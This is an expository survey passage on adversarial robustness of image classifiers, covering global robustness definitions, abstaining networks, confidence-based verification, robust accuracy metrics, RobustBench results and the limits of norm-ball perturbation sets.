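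ReLU units make these bounds less precise. When the bounds are too loose for a proof, SABRE tightens them by picking a unit and treating positive and negative differences as separate cases. SABRE is an incomplete verifier, but it solved more of 817 problems from aircraft collision avoidance and image recognition than the methods Fukuda and colleagues compared it with.

### Letting the model abstain

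Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, keep the condition on classes but add an output, ⊥, which means that the model declines to answer. Their condition is

f(x′) = f(x), or f(x) = ⊥, or f(x′) = ⊥,  whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

A path from one class to another now has to cross a strip of abstentions at least ε wide.

The network decides when to abstain by computing one extra score. Let y_i be its score for class i, let j be the class with the highest score, and let K_i be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of y_i. The extra score is

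y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε over all classes i other than j

This assumes the worst case, in which the predicted class's score falls as fast as it can while a competitor's rises as fast as it can. If y_⊥ is higher than y_j, the network abstains. For example, suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and every K is 2, so the gap between two scores can shrink at a rate of up to 4. At ε = 0.4, y_⊥ is 3 + 4 × 0.4 = 4.6, so the network answers. At ε = 0.6, it is 5.4, so the network abstains.

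Whenever the network answers at x, the original classifier is locally robust there with radius ε. To get the global property, Leino and colleagues replace ε with ε/2 in the formula. Suppose the network then answers "car" at x and "truck" at x′. The original classifier predicts "car" throughout the ball of radius ε/2 around x and "truck" throughout the same-sized ball around x′. The two points must be more than ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would lie in both balls and the classifier would have to assign it two classes.

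The check takes almost no computation at run time, because the K values hold for all inputs and can be computed in advance by multiplying together one norm per layer. The product may be far above the true Lipschitz constant, and then the network abstains more often than necessary. Leino and colleagues reduce this problem by counting ⊥ as a wrong answer during training, which pushes the network towards smaller K values. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their network correctly classified and certified 63% of test images at an l-2 radius of 1.58.

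A network that always abstains meets the definition, so a claim of global robustness means little without the abstention rate. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) reports that at an l-2 radius of 0.141, globally robust networks abstained on 20% of the images in a satellite test set and on 64% of those in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The definition also allows an attacker to turn an answer into an abstention, which may be harmless in a photo library but not in a car that has to keep driving.

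The guarantee fails if a K value is too low. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier programs for this kind of certification were unsound in exploitable ways. Many of them use power iteration, which improves an estimate of a layer's norm step by step and can stop below the true value. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof that the program meets its specification.

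### Requiring robustness only where the model is confident

Athavale and colleagues' 2024 definition uses the model's own confidence, conf(x), which is the highest of the probabilities that a softmax function computes from the scores. With a confidence threshold κ, the condition is

f(x′) = f(x)  whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ

Confidence-based global robustness means local robustness at every input where the model is confident. A good classifier should be able to meet this condition because it should be unsure near its decision boundaries. In one test, a verifier checked a network that classified loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. It found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7, but above 0.75 it proved the property even for large values of ε.

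In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) measure confidence by the highest score's lead over the second highest. (A probability above 0.9 requires a lead above ln 9, or about 2.2.) They compute the smallest lead that guarantees robustness instead of fixing a threshold. Their verifier, VHAGaR, narrows this value from below by searching for violations at higher and higher leads, and from above by proving that none exist past a certain lead. It handles l-infinity balls as well as changes such as rotating the image or covering part of it with a black square.

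For one MNIST network and an l-infinity radius of 0.05, the smallest safe lead was on average 25% of the largest lead that any input could produce. The highest lead in the dataset was 42%, so the guarantee covered at least some real digits. The safe lead estimated from 70,000 images in the dataset was only 12%, and using it would have classed many unsafe inputs as safe.

Other guarantees covered no real digits. For the same network and rotations of 10 degrees, the smallest safe lead was 79%, far above the lead on any image in the dataset. A smaller network had a safe lead of about 80% at an l-infinity radius of 0.1, while its highest lead on a real image was 73%. These theorems are correct, but the inputs they cover may never occur, because Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen count even meaningless noise as a possible input.

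A probability threshold has a similar weakness. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 changes no prediction, but it brings the softmax probabilities close together. If no input then exceeds the threshold, the network meets the definition without having become any more robust. Anyone who reports such a guarantee should also report how many ordinary inputs exceed the threshold.

In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2024 condition is often too strict. For example, a network might classify a photograph as "dog" with 95% confidence but, after a few pixels change, as "cat" with 60%. This does no harm if the system refers every prediction below 80% to a person. Their *symmetric* definition therefore requires the same class only if the model is confident at both x and x′. The 2024 definition is *asymmetric*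 because it applies whenever the model is confident at x, regardless of its confidence at x′.

In an example with one input x and two classes, the scores are x and 0. The confidence exceeds 75% when x is above about 1.1 or below about −1.1. Confident inputs of different classes are therefore at least about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric condition holds at ε = 1.5. The asymmetric condition fails at that ε because a change of 1.5 can move a confident input from just above 1.1 to about −0.4, where the class is different. It holds only for ε up to about 1.1, half the limit for the symmetric condition.

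If a model abstains whenever its confidence is at or below κ, the symmetric definition is exactly the condition that Leino and colleagues require. Their network computes for each input whether it has to abstain, whereas a fixed confidence threshold may be too low to meet the condition, so a verifier has to check it.

In tests of the 2026 tool TwoSafe, the weaker, symmetric property was sometimes much easier to prove than the asymmetric one. One network recognized activities such as walking or standing from wearable-sensor data. At ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9, TwoSafe proved the symmetric property in 11 seconds but returned no result for the asymmetric one within two hours. At a threshold of 0.6, it found a counterexample even to the symmetric property.

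The networks within reach of global verification have grown, but they are still small:

| Work | Condition | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues (2017) | limited change in scores | a few dozen nodes, against several hundred for local robustness |
| Athavale and colleagues (2024) | confidence at x | 50 neurons |
| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) | lead at x | 2,077 neurons |
| Athavale and colleagues (2026) | confidence at x, or at both x and x′ | 500 ReLU units |

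The sizes are not strictly comparable, since the verifiers solve different problems under different time limits. A proof for "every possible input" may also cover only part of the input space. For a collision-avoidance network, TwoSafe covered only a box in which three of the five inputs varied by 0.08 or less, on a scale from −1 to 1. Even for this box, the proof at ε = 0.001 and a threshold of 0.7 took almost two hours.

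### Allowing some changes of class

Sometimes a change of class is no great loss. A satellite image may show a highway running through a field, so that both "highway" and "annual crop" are reasonable answers. Leino and Fredrikson therefore look at the set Fᵏ(x) of the k classes with the highest scores. Their *relaxed top-K robustness* requires that

for some k ≤ K,  Fᵏ(x′) = Fᵏ(x)  for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

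(Their printed formula lets k differ from one x′ to the next, which is weaker, but their explanation and their certification method use one k for the whole ball.)

Suppose the scores are 3.0 for highway, 2.9 for annual crop and 0.5 for river, and no score can move by more than 0.2 within the ball. Highway and annual crop may swap places, so the model is not locally robust in the ordinary sense. But river cannot overtake either of them, so the top two classes remain the same and the condition holds with k = 2. The condition allows k to differ between inputs. If it required k = 2 everywhere, an image whose top class cannot change could still fail because its second and third classes might swap.

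*Affinity robustness* also requires the classes in the stable set to belong to a group approved in advance, such as crops that look alike from above. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define a related variant that forbids only changes into a particular class, so a network might be allowed to mistake a dog for a cat but not for a truck.

Both of Leino and Fredrikson's conditions are local, but like the original condition, they become global when a network abstains wherever it cannot certify them. Classes in the same stable set can then meet without a strip of abstentions between them. On the satellite images, relaxed robustness with K = 3 reduced abstentions from 20% to 7%, and approved groups of highways, rivers and crops reduced them to 15%. On CIFAR-100, K = 5 reduced them only from 64% to 56%.

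The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. The network may certify only that the answer is "highway or annual crop", and an attacker may be able to choose between the two. Somebody also has to decide which confusions are harmless for each application. A system that routes ambulances, for example, needs to distinguish highways from rivers.

### The argument that certification is futile

Izza and Marques-Silva draw a much broader conclusion from the impossibility proof, namely that efforts to certify robustness are necessarily futile. They start from a definition by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It says that a classifier is certifiably robust if, for any input x, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction is "constant within some set around x". The argument then goes as follows:

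1. Certified robustness requires a guarantee at any input x.
2. The guarantee covers a ball of radius ε around x, with the same ε everywhere, so certified robustness is the naive global definition in other words.
3. Every non-constant classifier on real-valued inputs has an input where it is not locally robust at any ε.
4. So nobody can certify the robustness of such a classifier.
5. Researchers who report robustness after checking a sample of inputs have merely missed the inputs where it fails, so their reports are wrong.

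They apply this to VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, which draws its test inputs from existing datasets. In their view, any classifier found locally robust by such a procedure is "guaranteed not to be so".

The mathematics in step 3 is correct, but step 2 misreads the definition. Cohen and colleagues wrote "some set", and in their method the size of the set depends on x. The method, randomized smoothing, turns a classifier f into a new one that predicts whichever class f gives most often when random Gaussian noise is added to x. If the most common class has probability p_A, the runner-up has p_B, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the new classifier's prediction is constant within an l-2 distance of

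R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two classes and σ = 0.5, the guaranteed radius is 0.64 if p_A is 0.9 but only 0.06 if p_A is 0.55. As the two probabilities approach each other, R shrinks to 0. Cohen and colleagues leave the prediction undefined at an exact tie, so the smoothed classifier has a positive radius wherever it makes a prediction, even though no single ε works for all inputs. (In practice they estimate the probabilities by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.)

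On this reading, a model can meet the definition, but meeting it guarantees very little, because a radius of a billionth would also count. The useful information is the size of the radii. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct predictions for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 but for only 12% at a radius of 3.

Step 5 has a different problem. A statement about all inputs can be false even when a statement about one of them is true. In the one-feature example, the model is locally robust at x = 1.0 with ε = 0.3, regardless of its behavior at 0.6946. A verifier's result in VNN-COMP is also a local claim.

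Leino and colleagues' network checks each input when it arrives, so certification need not rely on a sample either. The check works even if an attacker has already altered the input by up to ε. If the network certifies the altered input, the original lies inside the certified ball around it, so the network gives both the same class.

Another reply is that inputs near the boundary may be too rare to matter. If inputs in the one-feature example are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, only 0.2% of them lie within 0.001 of the switching point. Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and raise three objections:

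- Researchers have to infer the distribution from a tiny fraction of all inputs, and may get it wrong.
- An unlikely input is still possible.
- Verifiers treat every x′ in a ball as possible, which does not fit with drawing x from a distribution.

The last objection is weak, since a proof for the whole ball also covers the inputs in it that can actually occur. Unlikely inputs remain possible, but this only rules out absolute guarantees, and an engineer may accept a small, known risk. The worry about inferring the distribution is much more serious. The boundary region is also not always small in practice. The 64% abstention rate on CIFAR-100 partly reflects loose Lipschitz bounds, but the same network's ordinary accuracy was only 47%, so many of those images were probably hard to classify anyway.

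Certification can be useful, but the claim that a classifier is "certified robust" is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs and the radius. Izza and Marques-Silva are right that certifying a finite list of inputs does not by itself certify new ones. They remark that nobody would need a machine-learning model if the inputs in use were known in advance. A developer who certifies 10,000 test images and then deploys the model without checking each new input needs some further reason to expect similar results in use.

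## Robustness measured across a sample of inputs

Someone who tests a model on 10,000 images gets 10,000 local results but usually wants to report one number. Researchers combine the results in several ways, and which of two models looks more robust can depend on the method they use.

The table below compares two models on five test images. Each image's radius is the distance to the nearest input that the model assigns to a class other than the image's label. This is the robustness radius if the model classifies the image correctly, and 0 if it doesn't.

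| Model | Radii at the five images | Robust accuracy at 0.03 | Robust accuracy at 0.06 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 80% | 0% | 0.04 |
| B | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 60% | 60% | 0.12 |

At a radius of 0.03, model A is robust on 80% of the images and model B on 60%. When the radius is doubled to 0.06, model B is still robust on 60% of the images, but model A is robust on none.

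### Robust accuracy and robust risk

Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the model is right throughout the ball. For n images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it is

(1/n) × the number of images i for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε

At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and it can only stay the same or fall as ε grows.

Robust accuracy mixes two kinds of failure. All of model B's failures at 0.03 are images that it misclassifies without any changes. A model that classifies all five images correctly but has adversarial examples near two of them would also score 60%. Reports of robust accuracy should therefore include ordinary accuracy.

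A test set matters mostly as a sample of what the model will meet. The corresponding quantity for the whole data distribution is the expected robust risk,

R(ε) = P( some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y )

where x and its label y are drawn at random from the distribution. One minus the robust accuracy is an estimate of R(ε). If the true value of R(ε) is 38%, the estimate will usually be within 1 percentage point of it with 10,000 test images drawn independently from the same distribution, but only within about 10 points with 100.

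The other source of error is the search inside each ball. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is generally intractable, so most researchers count an image as robust if every attack they try on it fails. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, just as attacks give only an upper bound on a single radius. A verifier gives a lower bound.

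### Adversarial frequency and severity

Robust accuracy treats an image that fails after a tiny change like one that fails only near the edge of the ball. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, therefore use two numbers. With r(x) for the robustness radius, they are

adversarial frequency: φ(ε) = P( r(x) ≤ ε )

adversarial severity: μ(ε) = E[ r(x) | r(x) ≤ ε ]

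The frequency is the share of inputs that have an adversarial example within ε. The severity is the average radius of those inputs, so a smaller value is worse. At ε = 0.06, with the radii in the table, model A has a frequency of 100% and a severity of 0.04. Model B has a frequency of 40%, but its severity is 0, the worst possible value.

Bastani and colleagues measure r(x) from the model's own prediction, not the label, so a low frequency does not imply that the model is accurate.

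Severity can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose two images have radii of 5 and 19 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and ε is 20. The severity is their average, 12. If further training raises the larger radius from 19 to 21, that image drops out of the average and the severity falls to 5, although neither image has become less robust.

Something like this may have happened when Bastani and colleagues further trained a handwritten-digit network on adversarial examples from their own search method. The frequency at ε = 20 fell from 7.15% to 5.03%, but the severity also fell, from 12.4 to 11.7, and a lower severity is worse. They consider frequency more important and use severity mainly to compare networks with similar frequencies.

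Both numbers depend heavily on the search method. An older method gave a frequency of 1.32% for the original network, while the method of Bastani and colleagues gave 7.15%. Even 7.15% is a lower bound, because their method searches only the region around each image where the network is linear and may miss closer adversarial examples outside it. They also trained a copy of the network on examples from the older method. The frequency fell from 1.32% to 0.99% when measured with the older method, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with theirs, so the copy had mostly learned to resist the older method's search.

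### The average radius

Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, average the radii of all images in a test set T:

(1/|T|) Σ r(x), summed over every x in T

They work with l-0 distance, so the result is the average number of pixels that someone has to change to get a different class.

Their tool encloses this average between two bounds. For every combination of one pixel, then two, then three, it finds the values that most lower the predicted class's score. If the predicted class stays the same in every case, the lower bound for that image goes up. For the upper bound, the tool applies the most harmful changes one after another until the predicted class changes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a user can stop the tool at any time and still get valid bounds. But closing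 the gap between them may take too long. Twenty images of 784 pixels require 15,680 small optimization problems for single pixels, and over six million for pairs.

Ruan and colleagues call the average "global robustness". Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) object in *gRoMA* that this differs from the common definitions. The name is understandable, because researchers often recognize only local and global robustness. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, for example, sorts all robustness metrics into these two categories.

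If misclassified images count as having a radius of 0, the average radius equals the area under a graph of robust accuracy against ε. Model A's graph is a rectangle 80% high and 0.05 wide, with an area of 0.04. Model B's is 60% high and 0.2 wide, with an area of 0.12.

B is three times as robust as A by this measure, even though it misclassifies twice as many images. A few very robust images can offset many fragile ones in the average. If 99 images have a radius of 0 and one has a radius of 5, the average is 0.05, the same as if all 100 images had a radius of 0.05. A large radius also counts in full even if a change of that size would turn the image into a genuine example of another class.

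### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots R(ε) for every ε, so nobody has to choose a single ε or average the radii. Model A's curve stays at 20% until 0.05 and then jumps to 100%, while model B's stays at 40% until 0.2. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, recommend such curves as the standard tool for comparing models. They checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for only one radius.

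The risk curves of two classifiers can provably cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of radii with no radius in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers, both with perfect ordinary accuracy, such that one classifier has the lower risk at every radius in the first list and the other has the lower risk at every radius in the second.

In the proof, all inputs lie on a line, with class 0 on the left, class 1 on the right and a wide gap between them. One classifier switches class at the left end of the gap, so its risk at the listed radii depends only on how close the class 0 inputs are to that end. The other switches at the right end, so its risk depends only on how close the class 1 inputs are to that end. The two classes can be arranged independently, so the risk curves can be made to cross wherever one chooses.

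Real networks can change places too. Risse and colleagues attacked five small, publicly available networks for CIFAR-10 that differed in how their developers had trained them. Converted from error rates, the robust accuracies were:

| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| On adversarial examples | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| On a bound for the worst-case error | 57% | 43% | 27% |
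| For large margins, with adversarial examples | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| For large margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The network trained on adversarial examples is the best of the five at 1/255 and the worst of the four robustly trained ones at 8/255. It is last by only one point at 8/255, so a stronger attack could change its rank, but would be much less likely to close its 19-point gap to the leader.

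The ranking may also depend on the norm. For a linear classifier, the dual-norm rule implies that changing the norm only rescales the curve horizontally, by a factor that depends on the classifier's weights. The curves of two classifiers may therefore cross in l-2 but not in l-infinity. Risse and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in CIFAR-10 networks. At an l-infinity radius of 2/255, a network trained for l-2 robustness beat the network trained for several norms, but it lost at an l-2 radius of 0.1.

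A curve may also show that training targeted one radius. Two networks trained to withstand l-infinity changes of up to 0.1 had curves that bent at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundaries just past that radius. If so, the networks would do well in a test at 0.1 without being much more robust in general.

Even a full curve does not show which radii matter. That depends on the data. For example, the closest images from different classes are 0.88 apart in l-infinity distance in a sample of MNIST, but only 0.07 apart in a sample of German traffic signs.

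### Distributions of proven radii

Risse and colleagues estimated their curves with attacks. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used complete verifiers instead, so each radius in their distributions is a proven lower bound. They examined 12 networks for MNIST digits on the first 100 training and first 100 test images. For each image they searched a grid of radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. If the verifier proved robustness at 0.003 but found an adversarial example at 0.005, they recorded 0.003.

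Here, too, the order of two networks reversed as ε increased. For ε = 0.012, *net* was robust at 100% of the training images and *relu_4_1024* at 93%. For ε = 0.04, *net* was robust at 49% and *relu_4_1024* at 66%.

These percentages leave out images that a network misclassified. In the five-image example, the same rule would give both models 100% at a radius of 0.03, and B would match or beat A at every radius. Leaving out these images makes the distributions easier to interpret as robustness alone, but a model that misclassifies many images can still look very good. The networks' ordinary test accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%.

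Two networks with similar distributions of radii may be fragile on different images. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by radius for each network and compared the rankings. The correlation between two networks' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. For *net* and *relu_4_1024*, it was 0.13 on test images. A developer who cares about particular inputs needs the individual radii as well as the distribution.

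For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii did not depart significantly from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. There was also no statistically significant difference between training and test images. Bosman and colleagues conclude that it should be possible to determine a network's robustness without the heavy computation needed to evaluate many inputs.

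That seems optimistic. A test with at most 100 images per network can easily miss differences among the smallest radii, which matter most for safety. The pattern also failed for most of the networks trained on adversarial examples. On larger networks, the verifiers often ran out of time or memory. For one CIFAR-10 network, they could not answer any query for 62% of the test images.

### Classes with little or no robustness

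All these summaries pool the images, so a good overall figure does not guarantee that the model is robust on every class. If a class makes up a share s of the test set, overall robust accuracy can be as high as 1 − s even when robust accuracy on that class is 0. For example, a model with ten equally common classes that has a robust accuracy of 80% on nine of them and 0% on the tenth scores 72% overall. A group that makes up 1% of the images, such as photographs taken at night, can change the overall figure by at most 1 percentage point.

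The simplest remedy is to compute robust accuracy separately for each class and report the lowest value. Croce and colleagues broke down the results of many CIFAR-10 models this way and found large differences between classes. Robust accuracy was especially poor for deer under l-infinity attacks, but not under l-2 attacks. Models with higher overall robust accuracy generally had smaller relative differences between classes, but there were exceptions. One training method produced noticeably larger differences than others with about the same overall robust accuracy of 57%. Groups that are not classes are harder to check because somebody first has to label the images that belong to them.

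Levy and colleagues' tool gRoMA also measures classes separately, but it estimates a probability instead of looking for the worst case. With F_c(x) for the score of class c, the measure is

P( |F_c(x′) − F_c(x)| < τ )

where x is a random image of class c from a finite set and x′ is a random input within ε of it. The tool skips images that the model misclassifies, estimates the probability around each remaining image by sampling, and averages the results. It needs no access to the inside of the model. Levy and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 network with 100 images per class, ε = 0.04 and τ = 0.07. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes.

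These results are weak evidence that airplanes are the most robust class. Levy and colleagues expected airplanes to score high because all the pictures in that class showed one aircraft type, the Airbus A320-200. They also aimed for an error margin of 5%, which is over ten times the gap between the best and worst classes.

A high score under random changes does not rule out successful attacks. On the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 0% at a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. Levy and colleagues tested a different network with similar ordinary accuracy, and gRoMA used a larger radius of 0.04.

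### What the leading benchmark figure means

That leaderboard, RobustBench, is the usual reference for robust accuracy. Its best-known ranking covers CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. In April 2026, the leading model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. The best-known model from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Progress on this ranking has been slow since 2024, when Brian Bartoldson and colleagues published the leading model; *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still lists it first.

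CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, each a vector of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A robust accuracy of 73.71% means that the model classified 7,371 of them correctly and that none of the attacks tried, which could change each number by at most 8/255, caused it to misclassify them. It misclassified another 632 images without any attack, and attacks succeeded on the remaining 1,997.

The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four. Each runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to break. The last does not use the model's internal workings. If it breaks many images that the others could not, AutoAttack warns that the result may be unreliable.

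The figure is still an upper bound, and further attacks have lowered the figures for some models considerably. The runner-up's 75.28% under AutoAttack would have put it first, but another attack reduced this to 73.10%. Another model had a reported figure of 52.4%, which fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack and to 7.40% after more attempts with one of AutoAttack's attacks. The true value is known almost exactly for one model much further down the list, because a verifier proved robustness for 32.24% of the images and 32.64% withstood AutoAttack. However, that model's ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%.

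To keep the bounds reasonably tight, Croce and colleagues exclude models that tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust. These include models whose outputs do not respond to small input changes in a way that attacks can follow, and models that make random choices. Robust accuracy would also need a different definition for random models, because they can assign the same image different classes on different runs.

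The leading figure applies to one dataset, one norm and one radius. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the best model on RobustBench reaches only 42.66% robust accuracy at the same radius. Croce and colleagues warn that a model that does well on their benchmark is not guaranteed to be safe in use, because the changes it tests may not represent all realistic threats.

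## What a norm ball leaves out and what it wrongly includes

RobustBench's best-known ranking allows changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value in an image. The norm ball formed by these changes should contain the changes that a model ought to withstand and no others. If it omits harmless changes, such as a slight rotation, a model can pass the test and still make mistakes that no person would make. A model can also be penalized for correct answers if the ball includes changes that turn the image into an example of another class, because it can then pass only by misclassifying the changed image.

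### The case for norm balls

The main practical advantage of a small ball is that the same label applies to every image in it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) criticizes norm balls but grants this point, and adds that the rest of the input space is difficult to evaluate automatically. The condition is also precise, so two groups that test a model at the same norm and radius measure the same quantity, which RobustBench needs in order to rank models.

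A model must be robust within a small ball to be robust to any wider set of changes that contains the whole ball. A developer who needs a model to withstand noise, rotation and fog can therefore reject one that changes its answer under invisible noise, without testing rotation or fog.

Passing the norm-ball test is much less informative than failing it. Gilmer and colleagues say that the researchers who proposed the test in 2014 meant it as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. The models that did best were trained more or less directly on the test's criterion, and they did not seem to withstand other kinds of change.

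Distances in some norms match class labels better than in others. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared pairs of similar MNIST digits from different classes. A 7 and a 9 were 3.21 apart in l-2 and 0.996 apart in l-infinity. Changing each of the 784 pixels of the 7 by 0.25 in a random direction gives a grainy 7 that is 7.0 from the original in l-2 but only 0.25 in l-infinity. The original 7 is therefore closer to the 9 than to the grainy 7 in l-2, but closer to the grainy 7 in l-infinity, as it should be. This is a good argument for l-infinity, at least for noise.

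### Harmless changes outside the ball

If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by the full 8/255, the l-2 size of the change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is the largest possible within the ball.

If a 32 by 32 image of vertical black and white stripes, each four pixels wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, one column in four switches between black and white, which changes 768 numbers by 1. The l-2 distance is √768, or about 27.7, which is 16 times the largest l-2 distance the ball allows. The shifted image is still outside the ball if the stripes are two similar greys, 0.45 and 0.55, because the change has an l-2 size of 2.8 and an l-infinity size of 0.1. Even a smooth ramp from black at the left edge to white at the right moves just outside the ball when shifted, because neighbouring columns differ by 1/31, or 0.032, and the ball allows a change of only 8/255, or 0.031.

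The same is true of photographs. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured how far two slightly rotated and shifted pictures of this size, a dog and a horse, were from their originals. Each distance was at least 15.83 in l-2 and 0.87 in l-infinity.

Enlarging the ball does not solve the problem, because a large enough ball can include a blank grey square. Any image whose values all lie between 0.25 and 0.75 is at most 13.9 from that square in l-2 distance, so a ball of radius 15.83 around the image contains the square.

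Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested networks on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about 10% of their width and height. For each image they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts, and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. Some of the networks had been trained against l-infinity changes.

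| Dataset and training | Unchanged images | One random combination | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99% | 94% | 26% |
| MNIST, against l-infinity changes | 99% | 88% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93% | 61% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, against l-infinity changes | 80% | 58% | 6% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76% | 63% | 31% |

Training against l-infinity changes hardly improved robustness to rotation on CIFAR-10 and reduced it on MNIST. Networks fail on rotated images not only because rotation cuts off the corners. Engstrom and colleagues placed the CIFAR-10 images on a larger black background, so that nothing was cut off, and the worst-case accuracy was still only 7%.

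A 30-degree rotation is easy to see, but it shouldn't change the network's answer, and images get rotated whenever someone holds a camera at an angle. An attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network, because trying ten random combinations per image reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20%.

Networks can learn to cope with rotations if developers train them for it. The best method of Engstrom and colleagues raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3% to 82%. That only moves the problem, since the developer has to think of each kind of change in advance. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that any single type of change that is simple to define is probably insufficient, and gives fake eyeglasses and stickers as examples of attacks that are hard to specify mathematically at all. (The next section covers perturbation sets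 built to replace the ball.)

### Changes of class inside the ball

Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small distance between two images guarantees that people see the same thing in both. They recruited 399 participants for three studies, one for each of three norms. Each participant assigned 25 small images to one of ten classes each. One group saw original images, a second saw adversarial examples meant to fool a network but not people, and a third saw images altered to mislead both. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

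| Images and norm | Size of change | Originals | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-0 | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the third group, a member of the team edited the digits by hand. On CIFAR-10, a program made both kinds of altered image at the same distance from the original, one meant to have high structural similarity to it (a rough measure of how alike two images look to people) and the other low. People's accuracy on the two kinds differed by 32 percentage points for l-2 and 43 for l-infinity.

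The digit result is the most convincing. Participants gave wrong answers with an average confidence of 4.19 out of 5, so they clearly saw a different digit. For the CIFAR-10 images, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many had simply become hard to recognise. The radii were also large, since an l-infinity change of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits, and note that such limits might also stop attacks on networks. Later results count against the second possibility, because ordinarily trained networks fail completely at 8/255.

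Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked directly for changes of class that a robust model ignores. They call the result an *invariance-based adversarial example*. It is an input x* within distance ε of a correctly classified x that satisfies two conditions:

- f(x*) = f(x), so the model's answer stays the same.
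- c(x*) ≠ c(x), so the true class changes, and x* is still a recognisable member of some class.

An ordinary adversarial example is the reverse, because the model's answer changes and the true class doesn't.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, describes a program that makes such images from MNIST digits. The program takes a test digit, say an 8, and collects training digits of other classes. It rotates, shifts, shears and resizes these and picks a version close to the 8. For l-infinity, it then moves every pixel of the 8 towards that version by at most ε. For l-0, it groups the differing pixels into clusters, tries subsets of them, and keeps the result that is most like a real digit according to a generative model. The successful l-0 examples differed from the original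 digits in 25.9 of 784 pixels on average.

Forty people then labelled the images, which were mixed with unmodified digits. An image counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class. The program succeeded on 21% of images at an l-infinity radius of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit, and 88% of these succeeded at 0.4.

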